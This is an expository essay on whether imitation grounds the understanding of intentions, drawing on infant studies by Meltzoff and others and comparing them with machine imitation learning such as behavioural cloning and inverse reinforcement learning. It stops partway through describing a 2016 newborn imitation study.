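# Imitation and the understanding of intentions, in children and in machines that learn from demonstrations

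## What counts as imitation, and what counts as understanding an intention?

Imitation is copying another's behaviour after watching it. Children do it constantly, and some developmental psychologists think it is how they first come to see other people as having minds. Engineers train robots and computer programs on records of what people did, hoping the machine will pick up a skill and perhaps the purpose behind it. Researchers in both fields face the question of whether copying what someone does can reveal what they meant to do. The answer can depend on which meanings of "imitation", "intention" and "ground" are used, since each word has several in this literature.

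In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds an adult trying to pull apart a toy dumbbell made of two wooden cubes on plastic tubes, with one tube pushed inside the other. The adult gripped the cubes and pulled outwards, but one hand slipped off the end and the toy stayed whole. He failed twice more in the same way, then put the toy down in front of the child. Many of the children then pulled it apart, though they had not seen him do so, which raises the question of what they were copying.

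### Ways of copying

Suppose a child watches an adult try to pull an object apart, but the adult's hand slips off. The child could copy the slip, copy the pull, or separate the object, which she has never seen done. Carpenter and Call, in *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, sort such options by the kind of information the observer takes from a demonstration: the actions, their results, or the goal. (They later added the context, since an observer who does everything right can still fail if, for instance, a lid is stuck.) The traditional terms then correspond to different selections from this list.

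*Mimicry* is reproducing another's movements without representing what they were for. A mimic would grip the cubes, tug, and let a hand fly off, and would have no reason to be dissatisfied with the outcome. *Emulation* is reproducing the result of the action, or using what the action revealed about the objects, without copying the movements. After the failed pull the toy is as it was before, so an emulator has no result to reproduce, but may still have learned something useful, such as that the toy has two halves. Carpenter and Call use the term *goal emulation* for bringing about what the demonstrator was trying to bring about, by whatever method. The word "emulation" alone therefore does not indicate whether the observer has grasped a goal, and *The direct perception hypothesis* describes that point as controversial among researchers.

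*Stimulus enhancement* is simpler than any of these. The demonstrator's handling draws the observer's attention to an object, or to a part of it, and the observer then finds the result by tinkering. (When the handling draws attention to a place, the usual term is local enhancement.) The child grabs the two ends of the dumbbell because the adult's hands have been there, and a toddler who holds something by both ends may well pull. The toy comes apart, but she has learned nothing about the adult's action except where it happened.

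Meltzoff (2005), in *Imitation and Other Minds*, gives three conditions for the standard case of imitation: the observer produces behaviour similar to the model's; seeing the model's act causes the observer to do so; and the response comes about partly through an equivalence between what the model did and what the observer does. The observer need not be conscious of the equivalence, but some part of the system that produces the behaviour has to use it. This last condition excludes some behaviour that meets the first two. Suppose a child watches an adult pull on the ends of a toy, which draws her attention to the ends, and she then happens to tug them. She has done something similar to what the adult did, and has done it because she watched him, but she fails the equivalence condition because a match between his pulling and hers played no part in producing her behaviour.

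Carpenter and Call call "imitation" both a useful and a useless term, because some researchers use it for copying actions, some for learning new ones, and some for copying results and even intentions as well. In *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, Lopes, Melo and colleagues define imitation as goal-directed, which distinguishes it from mimicry. That definition suits some purposes but not the question here. If imitation requires the copier to grasp the goal already, then the definition guarantees that imitation involves understanding goals and rules out the claim that imitation comes first and produces that understanding. A better definition leaves the matter open by treating imitation as reproducing another's action because one saw it, using a match between the other's act and one's own. The copier may or may not represent what the act was for, and imitation without that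 representation is mimicry.

A child who pulls the dumbbell apart after watching a hand slip off it has not imitated what she saw, because she did not copy the failed attempt. Huang, Heyes and Charman make this point in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, using the ethologist W. H. Thorpe's older definition of imitation as the copying of a novel or otherwise improbable act. Meltzoff agrees that the right response in his test was to pursue the unfulfilled goal rather than copy the visible movement. The best-known evidence that toddlers read intentions therefore relies on their readiness to imitate, but the behaviour that counts as success is closer to goal emulation.

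### Goals, intentions and persons

"Understanding what he was trying to do" can also mean several things. Meltzoff distinguishes the end state of a purely physical pattern, the goal of an act, and an intention as a mental state. The words "dumbbell apart" can describe any of the three. A watcher might expect the halves to separate as she would expect a rolling ball to come out from behind a screen, which is extrapolation and requires no notion of purpose. She might instead see separation as the purpose of the pulling. Or she might think that the adult has separation in mind and that this mental state causes him to pull.

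A *goal* is the outcome at which someone directs an action, whether or not they achieve it. An *intention* is an agent's mental commitment to bring about a goal by some means. A watcher can recognize the goal without attributing an intention. If she sees the adult's pulls as directed at separating the object, she can predict another pull and finish the job herself without supposing that anything goes on in the adult's mind. Meltzoff thought his results ruled out mere extrapolation, but he granted that they could not show whether the children went beyond recognizing the goals of the acts and attributed intentions to the actors.

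Meltzoff borrows from the philosopher John Searle, who distinguishes at least two kinds of intention. A *prior intention* exists before the action and has the form "I will do x". Someone can have one and never act on it. An *intention in action* is present while a person moves on purpose, rather than by accident or reflex, and it can arise without planning. The adult's visible effort as his hand slips is fair evidence of an intention in action, but much poorer evidence of a prior intention. The pulls would look the same whether he had planned all morning to take the toy apart or thought of it as he picked it up. Meltzoff doubted that 18-month-olds think about prior intentions at all.

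Having a concept of *persons* is more general still. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* describes mindreading, the everyday ability to work out what others think and want, as treating other agents as having unobservable psychological states and processes. A child could infer one intention from one pair of straining hands without understanding that a whole class of beings has such states, even when sitting still, and that these states can differ from her own. The concept must also exclude things that lack such states. When an arrow misses, adults think that the archer, not the arrow, was trying to hit the target. A child with the concept of a person makes this distinction roughly correctly, even in cases new to her.

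### Three ways in which imitation could ground understanding

The claim that imitation "grounds" the understanding of intentions can mean that imitation causes that understanding, provides evidence for it, or is part of it. Different findings are relevant to each meaning.

The *causal* claim is that children come to understand intentions because they imitated. Meltzoff defends a version called the "like me" hypothesis, in which infants first match others' acts to their own and then attribute to others the mental states that accompany those acts in themselves. Michael Tomasello and others hold that children must understand intentions before they can properly imitate, which Meltzoff thinks "puts the cart before the horse". The causal claim would gain support if imitation reliably came first, and especially if extra practice at imitating improved children's later understanding. A correlation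 between the two would be weak evidence, because general intelligence or sociability might cause both. If children who had never been able to imitate understood intentions at the normal age, that would suggest imitation isn't necessary, though it might still be one of several ways to reach that understanding.

The *evidential* claim is about reasons for belief, which may be the copier's or a psychologist's. By pulling at the toy, the copier might learn how stiff it is and that a hand that slips has probably not let go on purpose. The claim about the copier would gain support if children who had tried an action judged its purpose better than children who had only watched. It is weaker where the same movement serves several purposes, because copying the movement then cannot distinguish between them. Psychologists use a child's copying as evidence about what the child understands. Huang and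 colleagues insist that such evidence supports a claim about intentions only once the experimenter has excluded other kinds of social learning, such as stimulus enhancement and emulation. Copying could be excellent evidence of understanding even if it did not help produce it, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever it did not cause.

The *constitutive* claim, which is the strongest, is that matching another's act with one's own is part of what it is to understand their intention. The matching must be an inner counterpart of imitation, since adults often understand one another's intentions without visibly copying anything. Evidence that people use this inner matching whenever they understand an action would support the claim but not prove it, because matching could always accompany understanding without being part of it. A single clear case of understanding without any matching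 would refute the claim. The causal claim could still be true in that case, if imitation had once helped to build an ability that now works without it.

An older philosophical dispute bears on which of these claims is plausible. According to *theory-theory*, people understand one another using a body of knowledge about how minds work, for example that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* describes it as the view that everyday competence with mental states requires, or is best explained by, having some kind of theory of mind. Imitation could provide data for such a theory without being part of it.

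According to *simulation theory*, people often represent others' mental states by re-creating those states in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* dates the theory's modern form to two 1986 articles by Robert Gordon and Jane Heal, who proposed it as a better account than theory-theory. Something like inner imitation fits easily into simulation theory, so the constitutive claim comes more naturally to simulationists, although simulating a person's reasons is different from matching their arm movements.

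### The same distinctions in machine learning

Suppose a robot arm faces the dumbbell. A *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the toy and the grippers are and whether the halves are joined. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as closing a gripper. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, when the robot is gripping both cubes, it might pull with probability 0.9 and let go with probability 0.1. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action according to how good it is for an agent, such as 1 when the toy is in two pieces and 0 otherwise. Researchers use it as a formal stand-in for the agent's goals. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries different actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward.

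A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and the actions an agent took in them, (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) explains that the learner gets these records but no reward signal to score its actions.

Machines can learn from demonstrations in two main ways. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, which is ordinary model fitting on labelled examples such as "in this state, the expert turned right". *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's actions, and the machine can then work out its own way of earning that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish between "how" an expert solves a task and "why" the expert behaves that way. *An Algorithmic Perspective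 on Imitation Learning* (2018) divides the field in the same way. Both works call both methods "imitation learning", which can mislead readers from psychology, where inferring a goal and pursuing it by one's own means would count as goal emulation rather than imitation.

Behavioural cloning resembles what psychologists call mimicry, and inverse reinforcement learning resembles what they call goal-reading. *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines* defines mimicry in the engineers' vocabulary, as copying the policies of others without an appreciation of their purpose.

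Lopes and colleagues go further and build both vocabularies into one formula. Their simulated observer scores each possible action in three ways: by its own preference for saving effort (Q_B), by how well the action reproduces the final effect (Q_E), and by how well it fits the demonstrator's most likely goal (Q_I). The total is a weighted sum,

Q_out = λ_B Q_B + λ_E Q_E + λ_I Q_I,

with positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose that actions A and B both lead from state X to state Y, that the observer finds B easier, and that the demonstrator does A. Both actions reproduce the effect, so each gets Q_E = 1. Ease gives B a score of 1 and A a score of 0. The goal score runs the other way, 1 for A and 0 for B, because the demonstrator could have used B and did not, which makes "reach Y by doing A" a likelier goal than plain "reach Y". The totals are λ_E + λ_I for A and λ_B + λ_E for B, and the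 observer copies A exactly when λ_I is larger than λ_B. The formula is instructive partly because it blurs the line that it was meant to draw. A "goal" here may include the action itself, and Lopes and colleagues accept that their observer can therefore copy an action without understanding any deeper purpose behind it.

Copying and inference also come apart in people. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* considers observers who watch another agent choose among slot machines. An observer who simply copies the choices does well if the two have similar tastes, and ends up with the outcomes she likes least if their tastes are opposed. An observer who knows the other's tastes can work backwards from the choices to what each machine tends to pay out, and then choose for herself. (The unknown in this case is the machines' payouts. In most inverse reinforcement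 learning it is the demonstrator's reward function.)

The comparison between children and machines is loose, partly because a toddler sees the adult's hands from outside and has to work out which of her own movements correspond to his. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) describes this as finding a correspondence between the actions and states of observer and mentor, and holds that a fully credible account of learning by observation has to deal with it. Standard behavioural cloning mostly avoids the problem because the record already lists the actions in terms the learner can use, as when a person steers the robot by remote control. In that case, the engineers have supplied the match between self and other that Meltzoff thinks is essential to imitation. Machines that learn from states alone, without a record of the actions, are closer to the child's position.

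A reward function also lacks parts of an intention. It ranks outcomes or actions, but it contains no commitment to pursue any of them and no plan for doing so. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the recorded behaviour came from an agent with an objective, so it would return a reward function even for the swings of a pendulum. A child, by contrast, has to work out which of the moving things around her have goals, and that is a large part of having the concept of a person.

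Pairing mimicry with behavioural cloning has a different weakness. Psychologists define mimicry by what the copier fails to represent, whereas engineers define behavioural cloning by what the training rewards, which is accurate prediction of the next action. Knowing that a system was trained this way therefore does not tell us whether it represents what the person was after. It might, because doing so helps it predict the person's actions, or it might predict them very well through some shortcut.

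## How could imitation give a child the concept of a person?

A baby can see her father's face but not her own, and she can feel only her own face move. Philosophers describe a similar gap between minds, since each of us feels our own wishes and efforts but sees only other people's behaviour. Meltzoff thinks infants come to understand other minds partly because they are born able to connect the movements they see in others with the movements they feel in themselves.

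The "like me" hypothesis therefore has to explain how a baby who can match other people's movements comes to understand that there are mental states behind those movements.

### From matching bodies to attributing mental states

The proposed path starts with an inborn link between seeing an act and performing it. Meltzoff's evidence for the link is that newborns copy facial gestures, but other researchers dispute that they do.

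Next, the baby learns from her own experience. When she wants a ball that has rolled under the sofa, she stretches and strains, feels her face tighten, and fails to get it. After many such episodes she has what Meltzoff calls a map between mind and behaviour, though so far it covers only herself. By the time they talk, toddlers clearly notice their own failures. "Uh-oh" is among their earliest words, and they use it when the result isn't what they intended.

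Finally, the child projects the states she knows from her own experience onto people who act as she has acted. When she sees the adult grip the dumbbell, strain, slip and try again, she attributes to him the effort she has felt when doing the same. She needs the inborn match to recognize his pulling as something she does too, and her own history of effort to have a state to project.

Meltzoff places his account between two older positions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that infants innately have the adult's everyday psychology, while the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget thought that they start out treating people like things. On Meltzoff's account, infants are born able to match the acts they see to acts of their own, but have to learn everyday psychology. This can be tested, because giving an infant a new experience of her own should then change how she interprets other people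 in the same situation.

### How the match is supposed to work

Meltzoff and Moore (1997), in *Explaining Facial Imitation*, call the mechanism *active intermodal mapping*. "Intermodal" means that it connects different senses, in this case sight and proprioception, the sense of where one's body parts are and how they are moving. A baby could copy a hand movement without this connection, because she can look at her own hand and compare it with the adult's, but she can't do this with her tongue.

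To imitate an adult who puts out his tongue, a baby first has to find the part of her own body that corresponds to the part he is moving. Meltzoff and Moore call this *organ identification*. They observed that newborns who watch a tongue often stop moving the rest of the body and move their own tongue, sometimes without putting it out. Newborns may recognize a few organs by shape, or by their characteristic motion, since a tongue slides in and out but does not bend at a joint as an arm does. Meltzoff and Moore lean towards shape but think the data are inconclusive.

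Even when she knows which part to move, she still has to learn how to move it. They suggest that she learns this through *body babbling*, repetitive movement that can begin in the womb and through which she builds up a sort of directory of the position each movement leads to. Vocal babbling similarly teaches her which sound each movement makes.

The directory describes positions as relations between organs, such as tongue to lips, tongue between lips, or tongue beyond lips. The theory depends on these relations as a common code. "Tongue between lips" can describe a face that one sees or feels, so the baby can compare the adult's face with her own. If the two descriptions differ, she tries to correct the difference in her next attempt, until they agree and she has matched him. Meltzoff and Moore think that registering this agreement is a primitive way of recognizing the other as like oneself.

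Their best illustration comes from ten 6-week-olds who watched an adult push his tongue out of the corner of his mouth. Nine of them began with a small tongue movement that did not go sideways. Their attempts then tended to improve in a regular order: the tongue went sideways, then sideways and slightly out, then fully out, and then fully out to the side. Seven of the ten also put the tongue out while turning the whole head, compared with nine of 30 infants who had seen other gestures. The adult had not turned his head, but turning the head does carry the tongue to the side. The error therefore suggests, though only tentatively with a group of ten, that the babies were working towards a result rather than responding by reflex.

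Meltzoff and Moore argue that a baby can tell herself from the adult even though she represents his acts and her own in a shared code. Her first attempts to copy him are poor, but she keeps correcting them to match what he did. This suggests that her attempts don't corrupt her record of his act, and so she must store the record of his act separately from the record of her own.

Meltzoff and Moore imagine an infant who is conscious but completely paralysed, and conclude that she would still have grounds for treating people as special, because she could identify their organs with her own. So the important cause is the inner match between other people's bodies and her own, and visible copying is one of its effects. This protects the hypothesis from the objection that some children cannot move well enough to imitate. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because an experimenter can count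 copied gestures but cannot easily tell whether an infant who copies nothing still has the match.

Jones (2012), in *Human Toddlers' Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors*, asked 160 children between 1 and 2½ to copy an adult who bent an arm to make an elbow and who moved the bent elbow sideways to hit a plastic cup. Each child saw the two movements 18 times. Almost no one under 2 copied either movement, although the children were almost certainly able to make both, and the younger children began by reproducing only the outcome. If children had a mechanism that matched seen acts to felt acts from birth, they should have been able to copy these movements. Meltzoff and Moore could answer that elbows are not on their list of organs that young infants may be able to identify, which runs from the brows to the feet. But the list does include arms, and for any part of the body that the inborn code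 leaves out, the child has to learn in some other way that another person "acts like me".

### Imitation as a test of who someone is

In *Why Faces Are Special to Infants*, Meltzoff and Moore suggest that very young babies treat what a face does as a clue to whose face it is, and that they re-enact a person's gesture to check that this is someone they have seen before.

The idea draws on an experiment in *Early Imitation Within a Functional Framework* (Meltzoff and Moore, 1992), which tested 32 six-week-olds. Each baby saw its mother and a male stranger in turn, one of whom opened their mouth while the other stuck out their tongue. Infants copied the stranger as well as they copied their mothers, so imitation at this age evidently does not depend on attachment. On the first trial, infants who watched the stranger's tongue stuck out their own 7 times on average, and those who watched their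 mother's did so 6.5 times, compared with about 4 times for infants who watched either adult open their mouth.

When the adults changed places, infants often stopped what they were doing, stared at the new arrival, and then made the previous person's gesture. In a later study, 6-week-olds saw an adult make a gesture one day and saw him again the next day with a neutral face. They responded by making the gesture from the day before. Meltzoff and Moore's interpretation is that the babies made the gesture to find out whether this was the person who makes it.

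The interpretation is ingenious, but a baby who simply repeated the last gesture she remembered would behave in much the same way. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to show that what she does next depends on whether the adult responds as expected. Identifying an individual also doesn't require crediting that individual with a mind, since a child can tell her own teddy bear from her brother's. If the proposal is right, babies would have a reason to copy people often, and so would get plenty of practice in relating other people's acts to their own.

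### When the adult copies the baby

To project, an infant must notice that someone else's act is the same as her own. Meltzoff (1990), in *Foundations for Developing a Concept of Self*, tested whether infants notice this by having adults copy 14-month-olds instead of the reverse.

In one experiment, each of 28 infants sat across a table from two adults, and all three had identical toys. One adult copied everything the infant did with the toy while the other sat still. The infants looked longer at the imitator and smiled at him more. They also tested him by staring at him while speeding up, or by stopping suddenly to see whether he stopped too. Infants might just prefer an adult who does something, so in a second experiment, with 56 other infants, both adults were active. One copied the infant in front of him, while the other copied a video of the previous infant. The infants still preferred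 the adult who was imitating them.

Timing could still explain the result, because the imitator moved when the baby moved, and infants might enjoy making things happen without noticing any resemblance. Meltzoff therefore tested another 56 infants using pairs of actions, such as shaking and sliding, or pounding and poking. When the baby shook her toy, one adult immediately shook his while the other slid his. When she slid hers, the first adult slid his and the other shook his. If she did any other action, both sat still. She now controlled both adults equally, and they differed only in whether their actions had the same form as hers. Infants again looked longer at the matching adult, smiled at him more and tested him more.

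This is good evidence that 14-month-olds recognize a resemblance in form between their acts and someone else's, but weaker evidence for the special code in Meltzoff and Moore's mechanism. A baby who shakes, slides, pounds or pokes a toy can see her own hand, so she could compare how her act looks with how the other person's looks. Only the remaining pair of acts, touching the toy to the mouth or to another part of the head or neck, resembles facial imitation, in which she sees the other person's act but feels her own.

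Meltzoff goes further and argues that only people can systematically match the form of what an infant does, so noticing a match gives infants a way to separate people from things. Checking this claim would require another experiment with a machine or a puppet as the imitator, since infants might respond to it just as warmly. The response to being imitated also changes with age. Six-week-olds pay attention to an adult who copies their mouth movements but do not test him by switching to something else. Meltzoff reports such testing from about 9 months, whereas *The Social Effect of “Being Imitated” in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* puts recognizing an imitator at 9 months and testing one at 14 to 18 months.

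The infants may instead have smiled because they took being copied as a sign of a relationship. Kudrnova, Spelke and Thomas (2024), in *Infants Infer Social Relationships Between Individuals Who Engage in Imitative Social Interactions*, studied 188 infants and toddlers who watched some characters imitate others. The children expected an imitator to respond to the distress of the one it had copied, and expected the one it had copied to respond in turn. They did not extend these expectations to a new partner, so they seem to treat the relationship as specific to that pair. A baby whom an adult copies may be learning "this one is with me" rather than that he belongs to a class of beings with minds. Being copied may still help him learn other things. Somogyi and Esseily (2014), in *Mimicry Enhances Observational Learning in 16-Month-Old Infants*, found that infants whose play an adult had mimicked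 learned more from a later demonstration of how to fetch a toy with a rake than infants who had played with the adult without being mimicked.

### Learning about others from one's own case

The studies that come closest to testing projection give infants a new experience of their own and then check whether it changes how they interpret someone else.

Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Amy Needham (2005) gave three-month-olds Velcro "sticky mittens" that picked up toys when the infants touched them, as Meltzoff and Brooks describe in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*. The infants then watched an adult's mittened hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys until they lost interest, and the experimenters swapped the toys' positions. Infants tend to look longer at what seems new to them, so a longer look indicates which change they noticed. Those who had used the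 mittens looked longer when the hand followed its old path to a new toy than when it followed a new path to the old toy. Infants who had not used the mittens showed no consistent difference. The practised infants had apparently registered which toy the adult was reaching for, not just where the hand went.

The infants may have learned this by watching, since each saw a mittened hand touch a toy during practice and another in the test. Biro and Leslie (2007) showed infants a Velcro-tipped rod picking up toys and got the same basic effect, so they concluded that acting for oneself has no privileged status. In *Learning from their own actions*, Gerson and Woodward (2013) directly compared 30 three-month-olds who acted with 30 who only observed, and found that acting had an effect that observing did not. The two findings are compatible if watching can sometimes be enough but acting teaches young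 infants more. But in a second study with 30 infants, Gerson and Woodward found that the benefit did not carry over broadly to a new context, at least after brief training. That is a problem for explaining how a child could get the concept of a person from practice with mittens, since the concept has to apply in situations the child hasn't practised.

Meltzoff and Brooks used blindfolds to rule out the possibility that infants were generalizing from one sight to a similar one. When a cloth covers an infant's eyes, the infant sees only darkness, which looks nothing like the partly covered face the infant sees when an adult wears the cloth.

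Twelve-month-olds normally follow the "gaze" of a blindfolded adult, looking where she turns her head. Meltzoff and Brooks randomly assigned 96 of them to three groups of 32. One group spent about seven minutes playing a game in which an opaque cloth repeatedly blocked their view of a toy. A second group played the same game for the same time with a cloth that had a window in it. The third group handled the opaque cloth only as it lay flat on the table. An adult then pulled an opaque blindfold over her eyes and turned towards one of two objects, four times. On each trial, infants scored +1 if they looked first at the object she faced, −1 if they looked first at the other, and 0 if they looked at neither, so total scores could range from −4 to +4.

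| Training | 12-month-olds | 18-month-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque cloth held up to the eyes | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Cloth with a window | 0.69 | – |
| Trick cloth | – | 1.04 |
| Cloth flat on the table | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Those who had found out that the cloth blocked their own view were the least likely to follow the blindfolded adult.

The right-hand column comes from another experiment, with 72 children in groups of 24. By 18 months children have usually stopped following a blindfolded adult, so more experience of opaque cloths would teach them little. Meltzoff and Brooks instead gave one group a trick cloth that looked opaque but that the children could see through when someone held it up. These children followed the blindfolded adult more than the others did. Her blindfold was an ordinary opaque one, so they mistakenly treated her as able to see, as projection predicts. They are unlikely to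 have picked up this belief outside the laboratory, and because the children were randomly assigned to groups, the difference can be attributed to the training.

The effects are modest. Training accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores among the younger infants and 11% among the older ones. A score of 0.56 over four trials means that correct looks outnumbered errors by one in about every seven trials.

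What the infants learned is also open to interpretation. They may have projected their own inner experience onto the adult, assuming that it was dark for her because it had gone dark for them. They may have learned a fact about the cloth, that nobody can see through it. Or they may have learned a spatial rule, that a cloth between a viewer and an object stops the viewer from seeing the object. Meltzoff and Brooks see particular merit in the spatial rule, and point out that even the fact about the cloth concerns seeing and is not purely physical. But a child who applies a rule about viewers already treats the adult as a viewer. The training would then have refined the child's understanding of when people can see, without giving her the idea that they see.

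Meltzoff suggests that infants understand closed eyes before they understand blindfolds because they have experience of closing their own eyes. Yet 9-month-olds turn to follow an adult's head whether her eyes are open or shut, and infants begin to distinguish the two cases only at about 10 to 12 months. If nine months of closing their own eyes is not enough, but seven minutes with a blindfold is enough for a 12-month-old, then something besides the infants' own experience must change between those ages. It could be the ability to apply that experience to other people, but this is the ability the hypothesis is meant to explain.

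Neither kind of training included imitation, by the infants or by the adult. The experiments support the claim that first-person experience changes how infants interpret others, but they do not test whether imitation connects the two. Meltzoff and Brooks also allow that infants might learn the same lesson by watching, for instance, a blindfolded adult who either fumbles for things or handles them skilfully.

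### Which comes first?

Meltzoff and Williamson (2013), in *Imitation*, describe imitation as an early building block for understanding minds, but add that this is "not settled ground". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Imitation*, Tomasello reverses the order: he thinks human imitation develops from an inherited tendency to see others as intentional beings, with social interaction playing an important part.

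Some of this disagreement is about the word "imitation", which for Tomasello requires understanding the other person's purpose and for Meltzoff does not. Both could then be right about the behaviour they have in mind. Early matching might help a baby understand intentions, and that understanding might later allow the child to copy more selectively. Meltzoff and Moore themselves say that imitation at 18 months differs from early imitation in its meaning and function.

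They do disagree about whether a child would come to see others as intentional beings without the early match, and the training studies don't settle the question. Tomasello could accept every blindfold result, because a 12-month-old who already knows that people can see would use a morning's experience with a blindfold to work out when they can't.

John Barresi and Chris Moore (1996) proposed that infants come to understand themselves and other people together, with neither coming first. On their account, an infant who wants a toy has first-person information about wanting, such as how the toy looks from where she is and the pull she feels towards it. When someone else wants the toy, she has third-person information, such as the person's face, direction of gaze and outstretched arm. When she and another person attend to the same thing or do the same thing together, she has both kinds of information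 at once and can combine them into a single concept of wanting that applies to either of them. Later she can use her imagination to fill in whichever kind is missing. Imitation matters because it creates occasions when both people are doing the same thing.

Another view, the "like you" view, is that infants first understand other people's actions and come to understand their own as a result. Hauf and Prinz, in *The understanding of own and others' actions during infancy*, reviewed research on influences in both directions and ran a study that varied whether infants acted or watched first. They found that infants' experience of acting affected their understanding of others' actions, but found no effect the other way. This favours projection over the "like you" view, though failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding one. It is also a little hard to reconcile with Meltzoff's own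 view that information flows both ways. His evidence that it flows from others to the self is that infants learn new acts from adults. In one experiment, two-thirds of 14-month-olds who had watched an adult touch a box with his forehead did the same a week later, and none of the infants who hadn't seen it did. But this is evidence that infants learn what to do from other people, which is different from learning from them what their own actions are for.

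### The objection to reasoning by analogy

Projection resembles the argument from analogy, an old answer to the question of how we know that other people have minds. In this argument, which John Stuart Mill defended, I know that pain makes me groan, I hear you groan, and I conclude that you are in pain. A common objection is that this generalizes from a single case. Ludwig Wittgenstein and P. F. Strawson raised the more basic question of whether I could even understand the conclusion.

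Wittgenstein remarked that it is not so easy to imagine someone else's pain on the model of my own, because I have to imagine a pain I do not feel on the model of one I do. If "pain" just means *this*, which I am now feeling, it is unclear what it would be for *this* to occur where I feel nothing. Strawson argued that I can ascribe experiences to myself only if I am also prepared to ascribe them to others. A concept that applied only to oneself would not be a concept of trying, so no one could start with such a concept and then extend it to other people.

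An infant who has strained at a stuck lid watches the adult strain at the dumbbell. Her idea of trying may or may not already apply to other people. If it does, projection may help her recognize when others are trying, but it did not give her the idea that they can try. If it does not, the resemblance between his pulling and hers can suggest only that there is more of the strain she feels, but she feels none while watching him.

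Meltzoff replies that the infant does not reason at all. She gives the other person's acts a felt meaning "not through a process of step-by-step formal reasoning", but because she processes the other person as like herself. This answers the complaint about reasoning from a single case, since on his account the infant draws no conclusion from evidence. Strawson's objection still applies, because it is about what the infant would be attributing to the other person, however quickly or automatically she does it.

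Meltzoff and Moore's common code suggests a better reply. The description "tongue between lips" fits the infant's own face and other people's from the start, so she never has to extend it from herself to them. If infants coded purposeful acts in the same neutral way, a description like "pulling to separate" could apply equally to the adult and to her, and there would be nothing to transfer. Meltzoff and Brooks move in this direction when they suggest that infants fit first-person experience and observations of others into one abstract framework. The drawback is that the infant's own experience loses its special role as the source of the concept and instead supplies rich detail about it, which brings the theory close to Barresi and Moore's.

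Matching tongue movements is also a long way from understanding that another person is trying to do something. The tongue a child sees and the tongue she feels can be in the same position, so one description can cover both. It is less obvious that the effort she feels and the clenched jaw she sees on someone else are two views of the same sort of thing, and the experiments on facial imitation do not show that the code extends to effort.

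Some critics think Meltzoff's account needs an inference, whatever he says. *Neonatal Imitation* divides the account into a recognition that the other is "like me" and an inference that the other therefore has mental states like mine. It proposes instead that the infant's own ability to reach for things lets her see another's reach as directed at something, without any thought that the two of them are alike. Meltzoff's remark about formal reasoning suggests that he would deny relying on such an inference, but he and Brooks do write that infants "infer" that the blindfolded adult cannot see. If he means only that the similarity affects perception, he and his critics are closer than they appear, though they would still differ over whether the infant registers the other *as* like herself. The 14-month-olds who stopped suddenly to see if their imitator would stop do seem to have been attending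 to the likeness, but that doesn't show that they needed to attend to it to see what other people's actions were for.

Meltzoff accepts that projection has limits. It suits purposeful action, desire, seeing and basic emotion, because these states show in the body. False beliefs do not show in this way, since someone who looks for his keys in the wrong drawer moves just as he would if they were there. Projection also gives others the states that the child herself would have, so she cannot use it to learn when theirs are different. The 18-month-olds with the trick cloth went wrong for this reason, treating the adult as able to see because they had been able to. Meltzoff thinks young infants probably cannot grasp that their own thoughts and feelings may differ from someone else's, and that this understanding requires further development.

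## Do newborns imitate, and does the theory need them to?

The first step in Meltzoff's account, an inborn link between seeing and doing, rests on evidence that newborns copy faces. A baby an hour old has never looked in a mirror and has barely met anyone, so if she copies an adult who sticks out his tongue, she can hardly have learned to match what she sees to her own movements. If newborns don't copy faces, children may still acquire the link later, but the account needs a different first step.

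### The early experiments

In 1977 Meltzoff and Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults' gestures, including sticking out the tongue, opening the mouth and moving the hand. The first experiment had only six babies. Young babies often stick out their tongues anyway, so the gestures had to serve as controls for one another. A baby who copies should stick out her tongue more often after seeing an adult do so than after seeing an adult open their mouth, and the reverse should hold for opening her mouth, whereas a baby who is merely excited should make all the gestures more often. In a second experiment, Meltzoff and Moore gave the babies two and a half minutes to respond.

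Babies can learn something in three weeks, so researchers turned to younger ones. Meltzoff and Moore tested 40 newborns aged between 42 minutes and 71 hours on tongue and mouth movements (1983), and another 40 aged 13 to 67 hours on tongue and head movements (1989). They reported imitation both times. In *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues list 23 such experiments from the first days of life, 22 of which had at least partly positive results. The exception tested 83 babies at about 40 hours old. The list can include only reported experiments, so any unreported failures would be missing.

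Meltzoff and Moore also claimed that babies imitate from memory, citing their 1994 experiment in which 6-week-olds repeated a gesture they had seen the day before. Each baby saw only one gesture, the parents did not know which gesture was being tested, and the babies had no contact with the experimenter between sessions. A simple reflex would not occur a day after the gesture. But by six weeks babies have spent many hours looking at faces, so the result is better evidence about what kind of response this is than about whether babies are born with it.

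### A test with more controls

For *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (2016), Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues recruited 106 babies and visited them at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks. The researchers expected to find imitation and wanted to know what it predicted about later development. At each visit an experimenter gave 11 one-minute demonstrations, alternating 15 seconds of action with 15 seconds of stillness. Nine were gestures: four with the face, two with the hand and three with the voice. The other two were a spoon poking through a tube and a box opening, as rough mechanical versions of a tongue and a mouth. The researchers counted how often the baby made each gesture during every demonstration, so the other ten demonstrations served as controls for each gesture.

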